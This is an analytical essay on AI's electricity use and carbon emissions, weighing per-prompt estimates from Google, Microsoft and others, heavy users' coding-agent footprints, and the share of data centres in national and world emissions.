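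Fleming and Su took the data centres' demand from the IEA's scenarios for 2035. American data centres used 187 TWh in 2024. In the Base Case they use 567 TWh in 2035, and gas supplies 42% of the power. In the Lift-Off Case, which assumes wider adoption of AI and fewer obstacles to building, they use 754 TWh, and gas supplies 45%. Fleming and Su multiplied each fuel's share by its carbon intensity and used two values for gas. The lower one, 486 grams per kWh, is from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The higher one, 988 grams, allows for more methane leaking during gas production and makes gas about as bad for the climate as coal.

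| Demand in 2035 | Gas at 486 g/kWh | Gas at 988 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Base Case, 567 TWh | 131 million tonnes, 16% of the allowance | 251 million tonnes, 31% |
| Lift-Off Case, 754 TWh | 183 million tonnes, 23% | 352 million tonnes, 44% |

The group reaches its headline figure of 44% only by assuming both the high demand and the high value for gas. In that case, other electricity users would have to cut emissions by 894 million tonnes to meet the target, compared with 565 million if renewables powered the data centres.

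The calculation in the right-hand column counts emissions in the numerator that the denominator leaves out. The 988 grams include methane that leaks before the gas reaches a power station, but the 804 million tonnes cover only the power sector, and the American emissions inventory counts those leaks under the oil and gas industry. The left-hand column is much closer to a fair comparison. The 352 million tonnes for the United States alone is about what the IEA's 2026 analysis projects for all the world's data centres in 2035.

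Other choices would raise the data centres' share. Many climate plans ask power stations to cut emissions faster than the rest of the economy, because clean electricity is easier to provide than clean steel or beef. Faster cuts would leave a smaller allowance, and data centres would take up more of it. Even 16% is a lot for an industry that used a little over 4% of the country's electricity in 2024. However, the figures cover all data centres, not just AI, and the target is not currently binding. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement, and Fleming and Su say only that a later government could reinstate the pledge.

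The biggest assumption is about fuel, since the same data centres would take up 2–3% of the allowance if they ran only on renewables. Bill McKibben, a veteran climate writer and campaigner, reaches a similar conclusion in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* He says the despairing question he hears most is what use clean energy is if AI will use it all. He suggests that AI may mainly give the fossil fuel industry "one last reason to expand". As evidence, he mentions that OpenAI hired a champion of natural gas from the first Trump administration to lead its energy policy. But he also thinks solar panels and batteries would be the cheap and obvious way to power data centres, and he blames the Trump administration for blocking them.

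McKibben is unusually frank about the weak point in his own side's forecasts. He quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry predicted that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. That forecast was far too high. The 2025 accounts provide evidence that the 1999 forecast lacked, because they show that AI's demand is real, but they can't show that it will triple by 2035. Lovins's story still offers environmentalists little comfort, because companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants in response to the 1999 forecast.

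A defender can also say that every use of electricity takes up some of the allowance, and that the arithmetic doesn't settle which use should give way. Critics respond by ranking the uses. In November 2026, during COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, 90 countries backed a pledge to speed up the switch from burning fuel directly to using electricity. *COP31* (2026), by the European campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, criticises the pledge for not requiring the electricity to be renewable, and lists the AI boom among the pressures that could stop fossil fuel use from falling. Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Energy Secretary at COP31* (2026) says homes, heating and essential public services should come before big tech. That is a political judgement, and someone who thinks AI is very useful will rank things differently.

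### What the critics ask for

Most of these critics want disclosure. Joshi wants companies to publish their total energy use and figures for images and video, which he thinks Google could easily produce. Fleming and Su want a public-interest test before any data centre gets a permit, rather than a general halt. The developer would have to say whom the site will serve and how it will affect emissions, water and electricity bills, and regulators would refuse permission where the harm outweighed the benefit. Approved sites would run on their own renewable power and pay for any new grid equipment.

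Bisnow's investigation suggests why disclosure matters to critics of AI's growth. Of 14 companies that own and develop data centres, half leave emissions from their customers' computing out of their climate targets, although those emissions make up most of a building's lifetime total. There has been some progress on disclosure, with Microsoft's 2026 report adding energy and water use by metropolitan area.

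Others want building to stop, at least for a while. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced that on 6 and 7 November communities in many European countries would demand an immediate moratorium on large data centres. Friends of the Earth wants to "put the brakes on" new ones until governments have clear plans and proper controls. Governments at the summit preferred a voluntary approach. *COP31 rallies for sustainable AI development* (Gibson, 2026) describes the launch of the Antalya AI Pledge, which the summit's presidency and the UN's telecommunications agency presented as a way to align AI with climate action. Beyond Fossil Fuels said the pledge had too few safeguards on energy use and fossil fuels and risked giving big technology companies a green stamp of approval, according to Haberler's *Beyond Fossil Fuels, Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'nde yeterli güvence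 görmüyor* (2026).

Belshaw wants regulation, and says people can support it without thinking AI is evil or wanting to ban it. He doesn't think blaming users is the best strategy. Joshi agrees that personal responsibility is a small part of the story, but he boycotts generative AI and encourages others to do the same. He says anyone doing it to save grams of carbon "like coins in a piggybank" won't achieve much. He thinks most people who refuse do so because they feel queasy about boosting the usage figures of an industry they consider unethical, and he calls a boycott politically powerful. If he is right, Masley's calculations of tiny savings don't address the boycott's purpose. But a political boycott has to change what companies build or what governments allow, and Joshi gives no evidence that this one has.

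## How much energy and carbon one use takes

Joshi and Masley both accept that an ordinary chatbot answer uses little energy, but they disagree about whether such answers are representative of AI use. That depends on what the published figures include and how much more energy heavier uses take.

### How researchers estimate the energy of a prompt

Researchers outside the AI companies usually base their estimates on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. They estimate how long a server takes to process the tokens in a typical exchange, then multiply that time by the power the server draws. Epoch AI reached its estimate of 0.3 Wh this way. A company can instead meter its own machines and divide the energy they used by the number of prompts they processed.

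Published estimates of the energy AI uses vary widely. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 of them and adjusted them all to cover the servers plus cooling and other overheads. Even then, the 33 estimates for a short chat answer ranged from 0.032 Wh, for a small open model, to 3.3 Wh, de Vries's figure from 2023. But the five estimates for the standard model in ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a comparable large service, ranged only from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

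The energy used per answer also depends heavily on how busy the server is. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, explains that a chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, from memory for every token it writes. If the chip is writing for 32 users at once, the energy for each reading is split among them, while someone running a model at home uses all of it for one answer. Adolf calculates that a 500-token answer from a mid-sized model on a new Mac Studio uses up to 2 Wh, about six times OpenAI's average for ChatGPT.

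Tests on lightly loaded machines overstate the energy commercial AI uses. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a 2026 Microsoft study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, found that some prominent estimates were 4 to 20 times too high for reasons like this. Its median for large models is 0.31 Wh per query, with half of all queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Microsoft sells AI services and benefits from a low figure, but Epoch AI's estimate is almost the same.

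Altman's 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query is also close to these figures. Willison quotes him comparing it to what an oven uses in a little over one second. In July 2026 Ostrovsky gave a higher estimate of about 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message. That includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which Epoch AI's earlier estimate left out.

### What Google measured

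The best-documented figure for energy per prompt is Google's. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the computers that serve the Gemini app, including those running the smaller models that sort and route requests. They divided the total energy used over a day or more by the number of prompts.

The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh in total. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. Machines that Google keeps idle to handle sudden demand or breakdowns used 0.02 Wh, and cooling, power conversion and other overheads used another 0.02 Wh.

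The count leaves out training, data storage, the user's own device and the outside network that carries the prompt to Google, but it is still broader than most. It is the only one of the 132 estimates with an energy value in Bahi's database that fully counts idle machines. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, in the most efficient tenth of their data centres, they got 0.10 Wh for the same median prompt. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) also found a large gap on newer Nvidia chips, where metering only the GPUs misses 41% to 45% of the power the system draws.

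Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is unusual because it is one model's average. Elsworth and colleagues worked out the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models, and found the one that served the middle prompt, instead of ranking individual prompts. Long requests to that model raise the figure, but requests to the heavier models hardly affect it, however much energy they use.

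### Why the median is the wrong number to multiply

Suppose ten people each send a prompt. Eight ask short questions, which use 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 Wh. The ninth asks for a long piece of reasoning that takes 4 Wh, and the tenth asks for a research report that takes 14 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh, but the total is 20 Wh, so the mean is 2 Wh. Multiplying the median by ten gives 3 Wh, which leaves out 85% of the energy. If the tenth person gives an agent a 150 Wh task instead, the mean rises to 15.6 Wh and the median stays at 0.3 Wh.

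Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and that share varies a lot over time. This is a good reason for using the median to describe a typical prompt, but calculating a total requires the mean, which is why Joshi asked Google for it.

Google's paper doesn't give a mean, but others have modelled the gap between the median and the mean. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four designs of large model. The median request used 0.297 Wh and the mean was 2.7 times that, at 0.797 Wh. The heaviest tenth of requests used 58% of the energy. They assumed the mix of requests, so the ratio is only illustrative. But according to Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*, the Microsoft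 study estimated that a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each, which is 2.4 times that study's median.

If Google's mean energy per prompt were 2.7 times its median, it would be about 0.65 Wh. That is probably too high, because Google's median already averages over every prompt to one model. Even at that figure, the light user's yearly emissions would rise from about one kilogram to under three.

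Garland and Heneghan estimate in a case study that a university with 20,000 students uses 17.3 megawatt-hours a year on AI, or less than 1 kWh per student. Multiplying a typical per-prompt figure by the number of visible prompts would give less than a third of that total, partly because some prompts set off further model calls that nobody sees. In their 2030 scenario, with many more agents at work, the true total is about 15 times the simple estimate, but still only about 14 kWh per student. Joshi is right that the median leaves out most of the energy, but correcting for this does not make ordinary chat a heavy use of energy.

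### Why Google's carbon figure is three times lower than the grid's

At the US average of roughly 370 grams of CO2 per kWh, using 0.24 Wh emits about 0.09 grams. Google's figure is 0.03 grams because it uses market-based accounting, and Elsworth and colleagues give enough detail to reproduce it.

In 2024 the grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kWh. Google deducted 251 grams for the clean power it had contracted to buy, which left 94. At that rate, 0.24 Wh produces 0.023 grams. Another 0.010 grams, mostly from making the hardware, brings the total to 0.033, which Google rounds to 0.03. Without the deduction, the electricity would produce 0.083 grams and the total would be 0.093.

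The deduction is fair only to the extent that Google's contracts added clean power to the grid, which the certificates Microsoft gave up did not. The calculation also uses yearly averages, so solar power generated at noon can offset the emissions from a prompt run on gas power at midnight.

The location-based figure is better for comparing a prompt with a kettle or an electric car, because people usually calculate the emissions of kettles and cars from the ordinary grid mix. The figure varies a lot by place. With the carbon intensities that Garland and Heneghan list, the same 0.24 Wh emits about 0.01 grams in France and 0.16 grams in India. Users seldom know which country's grid powered their prompt.

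Mistral's study of its model's whole life cycle put the figure at 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer, nearly 40 times Google's. Mistral did not disclose the energy per answer, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the accounting.

### From short answers to agent tasks

What the user asks for matters much more than the choice between 0.03 and 0.09 grams. The table gives the median and range of comparable published estimates for each kind of use, from Bahi's database. The last column shows how many times a day someone would have to do each thing for a year to emit 250 kilograms of CO2, roughly one passenger's share of a cross-country American flight. It assumes 370 grams of CO2 per kWh.

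| Use | Energy in Wh (range) | Multiple of a short answer | Daily uses that match the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 1 | 5,400 |
| One image | 1.2 (0.63–13) | 3.6 | 1,500 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 (2.5–6.0) | 8.5 | 640 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 14 | 390 |
| Short video clip | 124 (4.3–944) | 360 | 15 |
| One task given to an agent | 150 (60–290) | 440 | 12 |
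| One session with a coding agent | 321 (41–1,200) | 940 | 6 |
| A programmer's day with coding agents | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | 6,300 | just under 1 |

Bahi's figures support the IEA's "hundreds or thousands of times" for video and agents, but not for a typical reasoning answer, which takes about 14 times as much energy as a short answer. The top of the range for reasoning answers is 100 times.

Reasoning models write out long working, much of it hidden from the user, before they answer, and this extra text accounts for almost all the extra energy they use. *Where Does the Energy Go?* found that energy per token differed by less than 1% between a model's ordinary and extended thinking modes, but extended thinking produced 21% to 75% more tokens. The Microsoft study estimated a much larger increase in median energy use, from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh, assuming 300 tokens for an ordinary answer and 5,000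 for a long reasoning one. According to Mytton, if 10% of a billion daily queries were that long, total energy use would more than double.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares open models that score above 80% on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. GPU energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and the hardware.

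**Video** estimates have the widest range in the table, from 4.3 Wh for a fairly small open model to the 944 Wh that Ritchie doubted. In *Kee the Microwave Running*, Tangermann reports a finding by the AI company Hugging Face that doubling a clip's length quadruples its energy use, so a six-second clip takes four times as much energy as a three-second one.

*The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026) is the most detailed look at AI video in actual production. The Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy, produced it with funding from the BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify. The report's summary, *New report explores path to better understand and manage AI video emissions*, gives 50 to 100 grams of CO2e for a 5.4-second clip made with one particular model on the US grid. That includes training and hardware as well as running the model, and is about the same as a cup of coffee from a pod. Bahi's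 124 Wh roughly agrees, since it would emit about 46 grams from electricity alone. The 944 Wh figure would emit about 350 grams, several times more than the Carbon Trust's estimate.

Emissions per clip are a poor measure for professional work, though. In the Carbon Trust's case study, a production team generated more than 2,000 clips to make one short scene for a streaming series. If each clip had caused 50 to 100 grams of emissions, the scene would have caused 100 to 200 kilograms. The Carbon Trust found some signs that AI could use less energy than conventional production methods, but thought the data too uncertain for a firm conclusion. It also cites an analysis in which 84% of AI use went to models with no environmental disclosure.

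**Agents** use so much energy because at each step the model reads everything it has done so far, then writes a little more. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub's coding agent, whose median request carried 68,000 tokens of context, compared with about 1,000 for a chat. The model wrote only 247 tokens in reply. About 63,000 of the 68,000 came from a cache of results from earlier steps, which takes much less energy than processing them again.

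Nobody outside the companies knows how much less energy a model uses to re-read cached tokens than to process fresh ones, and this is the largest uncertainty in every agent estimate. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) counts the two separately, and its estimate for one set of coding work is about 25 times that of EcoLogits, the source of the figures in Masley's calculator. So his calculator may be a good guide for chat but still understate the energy used by work that involves a lot of re-reading.

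Bahi describes the agent figures as the least certain in the database because they come from the logs of only two people, the programmer Simon Couch (*Electricity use of AI coding agents*, 2026) and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (*The real energy use of agentic AI*, The Climate Brink). Couch's median session used 41 Wh and Hausfather's about 600 Wh. Much of that gap reflects the amount of work, since Hausfather's sessions processed around ten million tokens and Couch's about 600,000. Willison (2026) reports that Couch's daily use takes about as much electricity as 4,400 typical queries or one run of a dishwasher.

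### A heavy user's year

Hadley Wickham, a statistician who writes data analysis software, spent $5,871 on AI in a little over six months, almost all of it through coding agents. In *What’s the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, Wickham (2026) tried to estimate the climate impact of that use.

Most of the money went on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose energy use per token is not public. Wickham therefore started with Kimi K3, an open model whose speed on known hardware is published. A server with eight Nvidia chips draws about 12.7 kilowatts, or 15.9 with cooling and other overheads, and processes up to 48,000 tokens a second. Allowing for the server being only 75% busy, he estimated 0.14 kWh per million tokens. He pays $0.69 per million tokens for Kimi K3, so each dollar spent on it uses about 0.20 kWh.

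He then assumed that a dollar buys the same energy whichever model he uses. That gave about 1,200 kWh and 410 kilograms of CO2 for the six months, or 2,200 kWh and 780 kilograms a year. The yearly electricity is about a fifth of what an average American household uses.

Wickham's calculation counts idle time twice. A server that is 75% busy uses about 10% more energy *per token* than a fully busy one, but it draws less power in total. Wickham added the 10% to the server's total draw and also divided by the smaller number of tokens. The corrected figure is about 0.10 kWh per million tokens, which reduces the yearly total to roughly 1,700 kWh and 590 kilograms.

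Wickham admits that his assumption about price is shakier. If Anthropic and OpenAI charge a bigger markup than the companies that host Kimi K3, he has overestimated their models' energy use. Couch instead estimated the energy for each type of token, with a cached token using a fiftieth as much as a written one. Applied to Wickham's six billion tokens, 98% of them cached, Couch's figures give about 340 kWh for the six months, or roughly 230 kilograms a year. But Wickham leaves out training and chip manufacturing, which more than doubled the carbon in Masley's estimate for a single prompt.

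Other heavy users get similar results. Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into the coding agent Claude Code over eight weeks, triggering more than 14,000 model calls. He estimates in The Climate Brink that this work used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh a prompt. At that rate, his use would emit about 370 kilograms a year, with a range of 150 to 730. If he had counted his prompts as ordinary chat, his estimate for the eight weeks would have been 0.3 kWh. A third user, interviewed in RESET's *Reducing Energy Consumption With Vibe Coding*, measured emissions of 215 kilograms over four months, or about 650 a year.

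These three people use AI far more than most and were curious enough to measure it, so they don't represent the average user. But their measurements show that personal AI use is not always trivial. A few hundred kilograms a year is hundreds of times what the light user's prompts emit, and about as much as Masley says someone saves by going vegan, a saving he considers worth mentioning. It is also well above 1% of an American's footprint, his threshold for whether a use matters.

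### Where use stops being trivial

Wickham compared his agents' emissions with those of his flights. In twelve months he took 45 flights, which covered 137,000 kilometres and emitted an estimated 25,400 kilograms. His agents' 780 kilograms came to about 3% of that, but the share is low because he flew so much. For someone who takes one cross-country flight a year, agent use like Wickham's would emit around two or three times as much as the flight.

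No realistic amount of chat use is comparable to flying, since matching that one flight would take more than 5,000 short answers a day. It would take nearly 400 reasoning answers a day, or about 12 agent tasks (6 to 31, given the uncertainty in the energy per task). At Wickham's rate, 12 tasks a day would use about $300 of tokens a month. Fifteen short video clips a day would also match the flight.

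Emissions from driving are harder to match. By Hausfather's comparison, a typical American petrol car emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, and it would take some 230 agent tasks a day to equal that. Wickham's use comes to between an eighth and a sixth of the car's emissions. It would be around half the driving emissions of a typical British adult, who drives much less.

Few people are near these levels yet. Ostrovsky writes that more than 90% of Americans who use AI rely on free chatbots. But a small group of heavy users can account for a large share of the energy, as the two long requests did among the ten made-up prompts. Hausfather cites an Anthropic finding that 97% of the use of its API, which programmers and businesses use to connect their software to its models, now follows patterns associated with agents.

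## How large the total is beside other sectors

To calculate AI's total emissions, researchers estimate how much electricity data centres use, multiply it by the carbon intensity of the power supply, and then try to work out AI's share. They can't add up individual uses because companies don't publish how many short answers, videos and agent tasks they serve. The estimates of data centre electricity use are now fairly solid, but AI's share is still largely guesswork.

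### The world's data centres

The IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 is a little under 2% of the world's electricity use. The agency expects about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3%, and thinks shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections make a much steeper rise before then less likely. It projects that data centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies roughly 175 million tonnes today.

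In June 2026, the United Nations University, the UN's research arm, estimated that data centres used 448 TWh of electricity and emitted 189 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, according to the Associated Press story *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*. That is about as much CO2 as Argentina emits. The university projects 935 TWh and 399 million tonnes for 2030.

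The UN University and the IEA nearly agree about electricity use and differ mainly about how fast power stations will get cleaner. Dividing the UN University's emissions by its electricity gives 422 grams per kWh in 2025 and 427 in 2030, so its projection assumes almost no change. The IEA projects 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035 from at least 950 TWh, which is at most 368 grams per kWh.

Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, estimates a much higher 286 million tonnes for 2025. The IEA's 485 TWh would produce that much only if generating each kWh emitted 590 grams, far above the world average. At the UN University's carbon intensity, it would take 678 TWh. Allianz Trade must therefore be assuming more electricity or dirtier power, or also counting something else, such as hardware manufacturing. The 189 million tonnes is the better figure to compare with other sectors because it covers only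 data centres' electricity use.

Investors also seem to regard the total as modest. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found no general boost for energy companies, because AI's demand is too small compared with the whole energy sector. Makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment did become more closely tied to AI.

### How much of it is AI

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, or 32% of the data centre total. At 422 grams of CO2 per kWh, that is about 65 million tonnes, roughly twice what Masley attributed to all AI in 2024. AI's share is uncertain, and Gilbert's estimate, published in 2025, was only 14%.

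Figures for AI-focused buildings are only a rough measure of AI's energy use, because those buildings are also used for other work and some AI runs in ordinary data centres. No company publishes a figure for generative AI alone. If it used half the electricity in AI-focused buildings, it would account for 16% of data centre electricity use and about 33 million tonnes of emissions, but nobody outside the companies knows whether half is too high or too low.

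One peer-reviewed study, *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025), tried to isolate AI in the United States. It projected that AI servers could add 24 to 44 million tonnes of CO2e a year between 2024 and 2030. Marshall (2025), in *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*, equated this to the emissions of 5 to 10 million extra cars, which fits the 4.6 tonnes a typical American car emits a year. The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* describes a widely shared headline that gave the figure as 24 million cars, probably because someone misread tonnes as cars.

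AI's share is rising. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. That would be half of all data centre use, and the increase would account for two thirds of the growth in data centre use by then.

### The Harvard count of American data centres

The most detailed estimate covers only the largest American data centers. Researchers at Harvard's school of public health built it because operators rarely publish where these sites are or how much power they draw. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June, describes the method.

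They checked a commercial list of 675 "hyperscale" data centres, the largest class, against satellite images and maps of building outlines. They could confirm and measure 403 sites, with an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts. Few sites run at full capacity, and nobody outside the companies knows how close each one gets, so the researchers tried four average rates of use between 48% and 70%, with 58% as the central value. Multiplying 403 sites by 39.9 megawatts, 8,760 hours in a year and 0.58 gives about 82 TWh for May 2024 to April 2025, or 1.8% of American electricity. The four rates give a range of 68 to 99 TWh.

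They then matched each site to its regional grid and assumed that every power plant there supplied it in proportion to the plant's output. A plant that generates a tenth of a region's electricity therefore accounts for a tenth of each data centre's supply. By this location-based method, which uses average emissions, gas supplied 38% of the electricity and coal 15%.

The emissions estimate has fallen by half since the start of 2026. An earlier draft of *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 52 million tonnes, and the June preprint gave 45 million. The version published in *Nature Sustainability* in November gave 25.7 million, according to the Associated Press report *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026). *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data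 Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026), Dominici's own account of the research, gives the same number.

| Version | Electricity | Carbon intensity | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2026 | about 93 TWh (implied) | about 560 g/kWh | over 52 million tonnes |
| Preprint, June 2026 | 82 TWh | 545 g/kWh | 45 million tonnes (37–54) |
| Published, November 2026 | 82 TWh | 314 g/kWh | 25.7 million tonnes (21–31) |

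The first drop appears to come from changes to two inputs. The draft's numbers are consistent with sites running at about 66% of capacity, which the researchers later decided was probably too high, and with an older set of power plant data.

The second drop comes entirely from carbon intensity, since the electricity didn't change. EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) gives the published intensity as 314 grams per kWh, which matches 25.7 million tonnes divided by 82 TWh. The most likely cause is the choice of denominator. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which supplied the power plant data, publishes two kinds of regional emission rate. One divides emissions by all the electricity a region generates, and the other divides them only by the electricity from plants that burn fuel, which excludes nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power. The preprint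 labels its regional rates "combustion" intensities in a passage on data sources.

The fuel mix supports this explanation. Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, so an average of 545 grams would mean that the fossil plants emitted about 1,010 grams per kWh. Coal plants emit about that much, but most of the fossil power came from gas plants, which emit around 400. At 1,000 grams for coal and 400 for gas, the mix averages about 305 grams, close to the published figure. The November estimate is almost certainly better.

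The correction also changed the estimate of how carbon-intensive the big data centres' power is. The June preprint put it at 48% above the national average, with 90% of the centres' demand in regions dirtier than average. The published version puts it about 10% below average (314 grams against 348), with only a quarter of the demand in dirtier regions. Masley's estimate for a prompt included an allowance for data centres buying dirtier power than other users, which the published figures don't support for the largest American sites. But the method uses yearly averages and may miss generators that supply a site directly, such as the gas turbines in Memphis.

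An older estimate probably needs the same correction. Wisconsin Energy Institute's *AI's emissions are about to skyrocket even further* describes a paper by researchers at Harvard and UCLA that attributed 105 million tonnes to 2,132 American data centres in the year to August 2024. If the paper used the same kind of rate, the corrected figure would be about 60 million. A simpler calculation gives a similar result, since all American data centres used 200 TWh in 2024, which at 314 grams per kilowatt-hour makes 63 million tonnes.

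The published study's total is too low, but probably not by as much as Emily Atkin, who writes the climate newsletter HEATED, suggests. She called the study "a massive, massive undercount" because it left out 272 possible sites, and she gave its result as 31 million tonnes, which is the top of the range. The researchers estimate that in the central case their sample covers 68% of the electricity used by American hyperscale sites, so full coverage would raise the central estimate from 25.7 million tonnes to about 38 million. Construction since April 2025 will have raised the true figure further.

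The researchers had no way to separate AI from the other computing at each site, so the study doesn't show how much of this is AI. The last peer-reviewed estimate was that hyperscale sites used about 23 TWh and emitted 10.5 million tonnes in 2018. Electricity use has since grown about 3.6 times and emissions about 2.4 times, and some of that growth came before the chatbot boom.

Borenstein and McDermott compared the 403 sites to Denmark, which emits about the same amount of CO2. Denmark has only six million people, a fairly clean grid and less than 0.1% of the world's emissions, so the comparison can make the total sound larger than it is. They also quoted Dominici comparing the sites' emissions to Michigan's, but her own article compares their electricity use, and Michigan's emissions are several times higher than the sites'. Comparing data centres with other industries avoids these problems.

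### Beside cars, cement and aircraft

To compare sectors fairly, the table counts only CO2 from operation for every sector. This comes from the fuel that vehicles and aircraft burn, from fuel and chemical reactions in cement kilns, and from generating the electricity that data centres and networks use. The table leaves out emissions from making cars, aircraft, chips and buildings. The figures for the other sectors are round numbers for recent years, and the world total is about 38 billion tonnes.

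| Sector | CO2 a year | Share of the world's CO2 | Growth that would add 28 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road transport | about 6 billion tonnes | 16% | 0.5% |
| Cement | about 2.4 billion | 6% | 1.2% |
| Aviation | about 950 million | 2.5% | 3% |
| All data centres | 189 million | 0.5% | 17% |
| Telecoms networks | 110–150 million | 0.3–0.4% | – |
| AI-focused data centres | about 65 million | 0.2% | – |

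Road transport emits about 30 times as much as all the world's data centres and about 90 times as much as the AI-focused ones. Even Allianz Trade's 286 million tonnes would be less than a third of aviation's CO2. Aviation also warms the planet through vapour trails, which aren't in the table, so the real gap is wider.

The figure for telecoms networks is based on the assumption that they used between 260 and 360 TWh in 2022, at the same carbon intensity as data centres. This puts networks in the same range as data centres. Streaming doesn't need its own row because the totals for data centres and networks already include its electricity, apart from what the viewer's screen uses. Phones and laptops are harder to compare because a large part of their footprint comes from manufacture, which would have to be counted for AI chips as well.

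Leaving out manufacture understates data centres' emissions. Company accounts include it, and the six companies in Bisnow's count reported emissions 30 million tonnes higher than the year before, though not all of the increase comes from data centres.

The last column compares the sectors by growth. Data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, which would add about 28 million tonnes of CO2 if carbon intensity stayed constant. Aviation would add the same amount by growing 3%, and road transport by growing half a percent. Data centres are growing much faster than these sectors, but they emit so much less that an ordinary year's growth in flying can add as much CO2.

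### Every ChatGPT prompt in the world

The best count of ChatGPT's traffic is still about 2.5 billion prompts a day, from July 2025. If each prompt used 0.24 Wh, Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt, the total would be 0.6 gigawatt-hours a day, or 0.22 TWh a year. That is 0.045% of the electricity that data centres use, 0.14% of what the AI-focused ones use, and about a fortieth of what Americans use for microwaving.

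The total is too low because it uses a median and an old count. In Garland and Heneghan's simulation, the mean was 2.7 times the median, and the IEA says the main AI providers reported that active users tripled over the past year. If the same ratio applies here and traffic has also tripled, the total is still only 1.8 TWh, which is 0.4% of data centre electricity and just over 1% of the electricity used by AI-focused data centres.

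About two thirds of data centre electricity, some 330 TWh, goes to buildings that don't focus on AI. They store files and run websites, company software, payments and video services. The rest goes to AI-focused buildings, mostly for work other than chat, such as training, video and agents.

Agents could become a large part of the total quite quickly. If ten million programmers each used 2,150 Wh, the median in Bahi's database, on coding agents every working day, they would need about 5.4 TWh a year. That is roughly 25 times the first estimate for all of ChatGPT's prompts, for a small fraction of the users. It would still be only 3.5% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

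If "everyday use" means asking a chatbot questions, it directly causes very little of the total. Its indirect effect, through the data centers it encourages companies to build, is harder to estimate because companies are also building them for business customers and future products.

### What percentage would count as a problem

One way to answer Joshi's question about what percentage would matter is to look at the emissions governments already treat as a problem. They worry about aviation, which emits 2.5% of the world's CO2, and they expect Denmark to cut its emissions, which are less than 0.1%. By that standard, data centres' 0.5% is enough for governments to ask them to clean up.

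All the world's data centres together produce about 0.5% of CO2 emissions. That is far too little to be a disaster or to make AI a leading cause of climate change today.

Joshi's question has more force when applied to future emissions. If data centre electricity kept growing at 17% a year and power got no cleaner, emissions would double in about four and a half years and reach aviation's present level around 2035. The IEA expects well under half that amount, because it thinks growth will slow and power will get cleaner. Some forecasts for particular places are much worse. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) reports that developers are turning to their own gas plants. A 20% rise on the American power sector's 1,450 million tonnes would be 290 million tonnes, more than all the world's data centres emit now. Developers may never build many of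 these plants. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that only about one in five American projects for on-site gas power had started clearing land or building.

The size of the share also depends on the total used for comparison. The Center for Biological Diversity's 16% to 44% are shares of the emissions a climate target would allow, while the IEA's 2% is a share of what it expects the world's power sector to emit. The first kind of figure is more useful to someone who expects countries to meet their targets, and the second to someone who expects them to miss.

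Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that air pollution and greenhouse gases from American data centres cause about $25 billion in damage, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. That is about 5% of what the industry adds to GDP, although in some places the damage exceeds the industry's contribution. He estimates that planned expansion could raise the damage by up to 85% in the near term. His preliminary comparison suggests that the harm from AI's energy use is small beside the productivity gains AI might bring.

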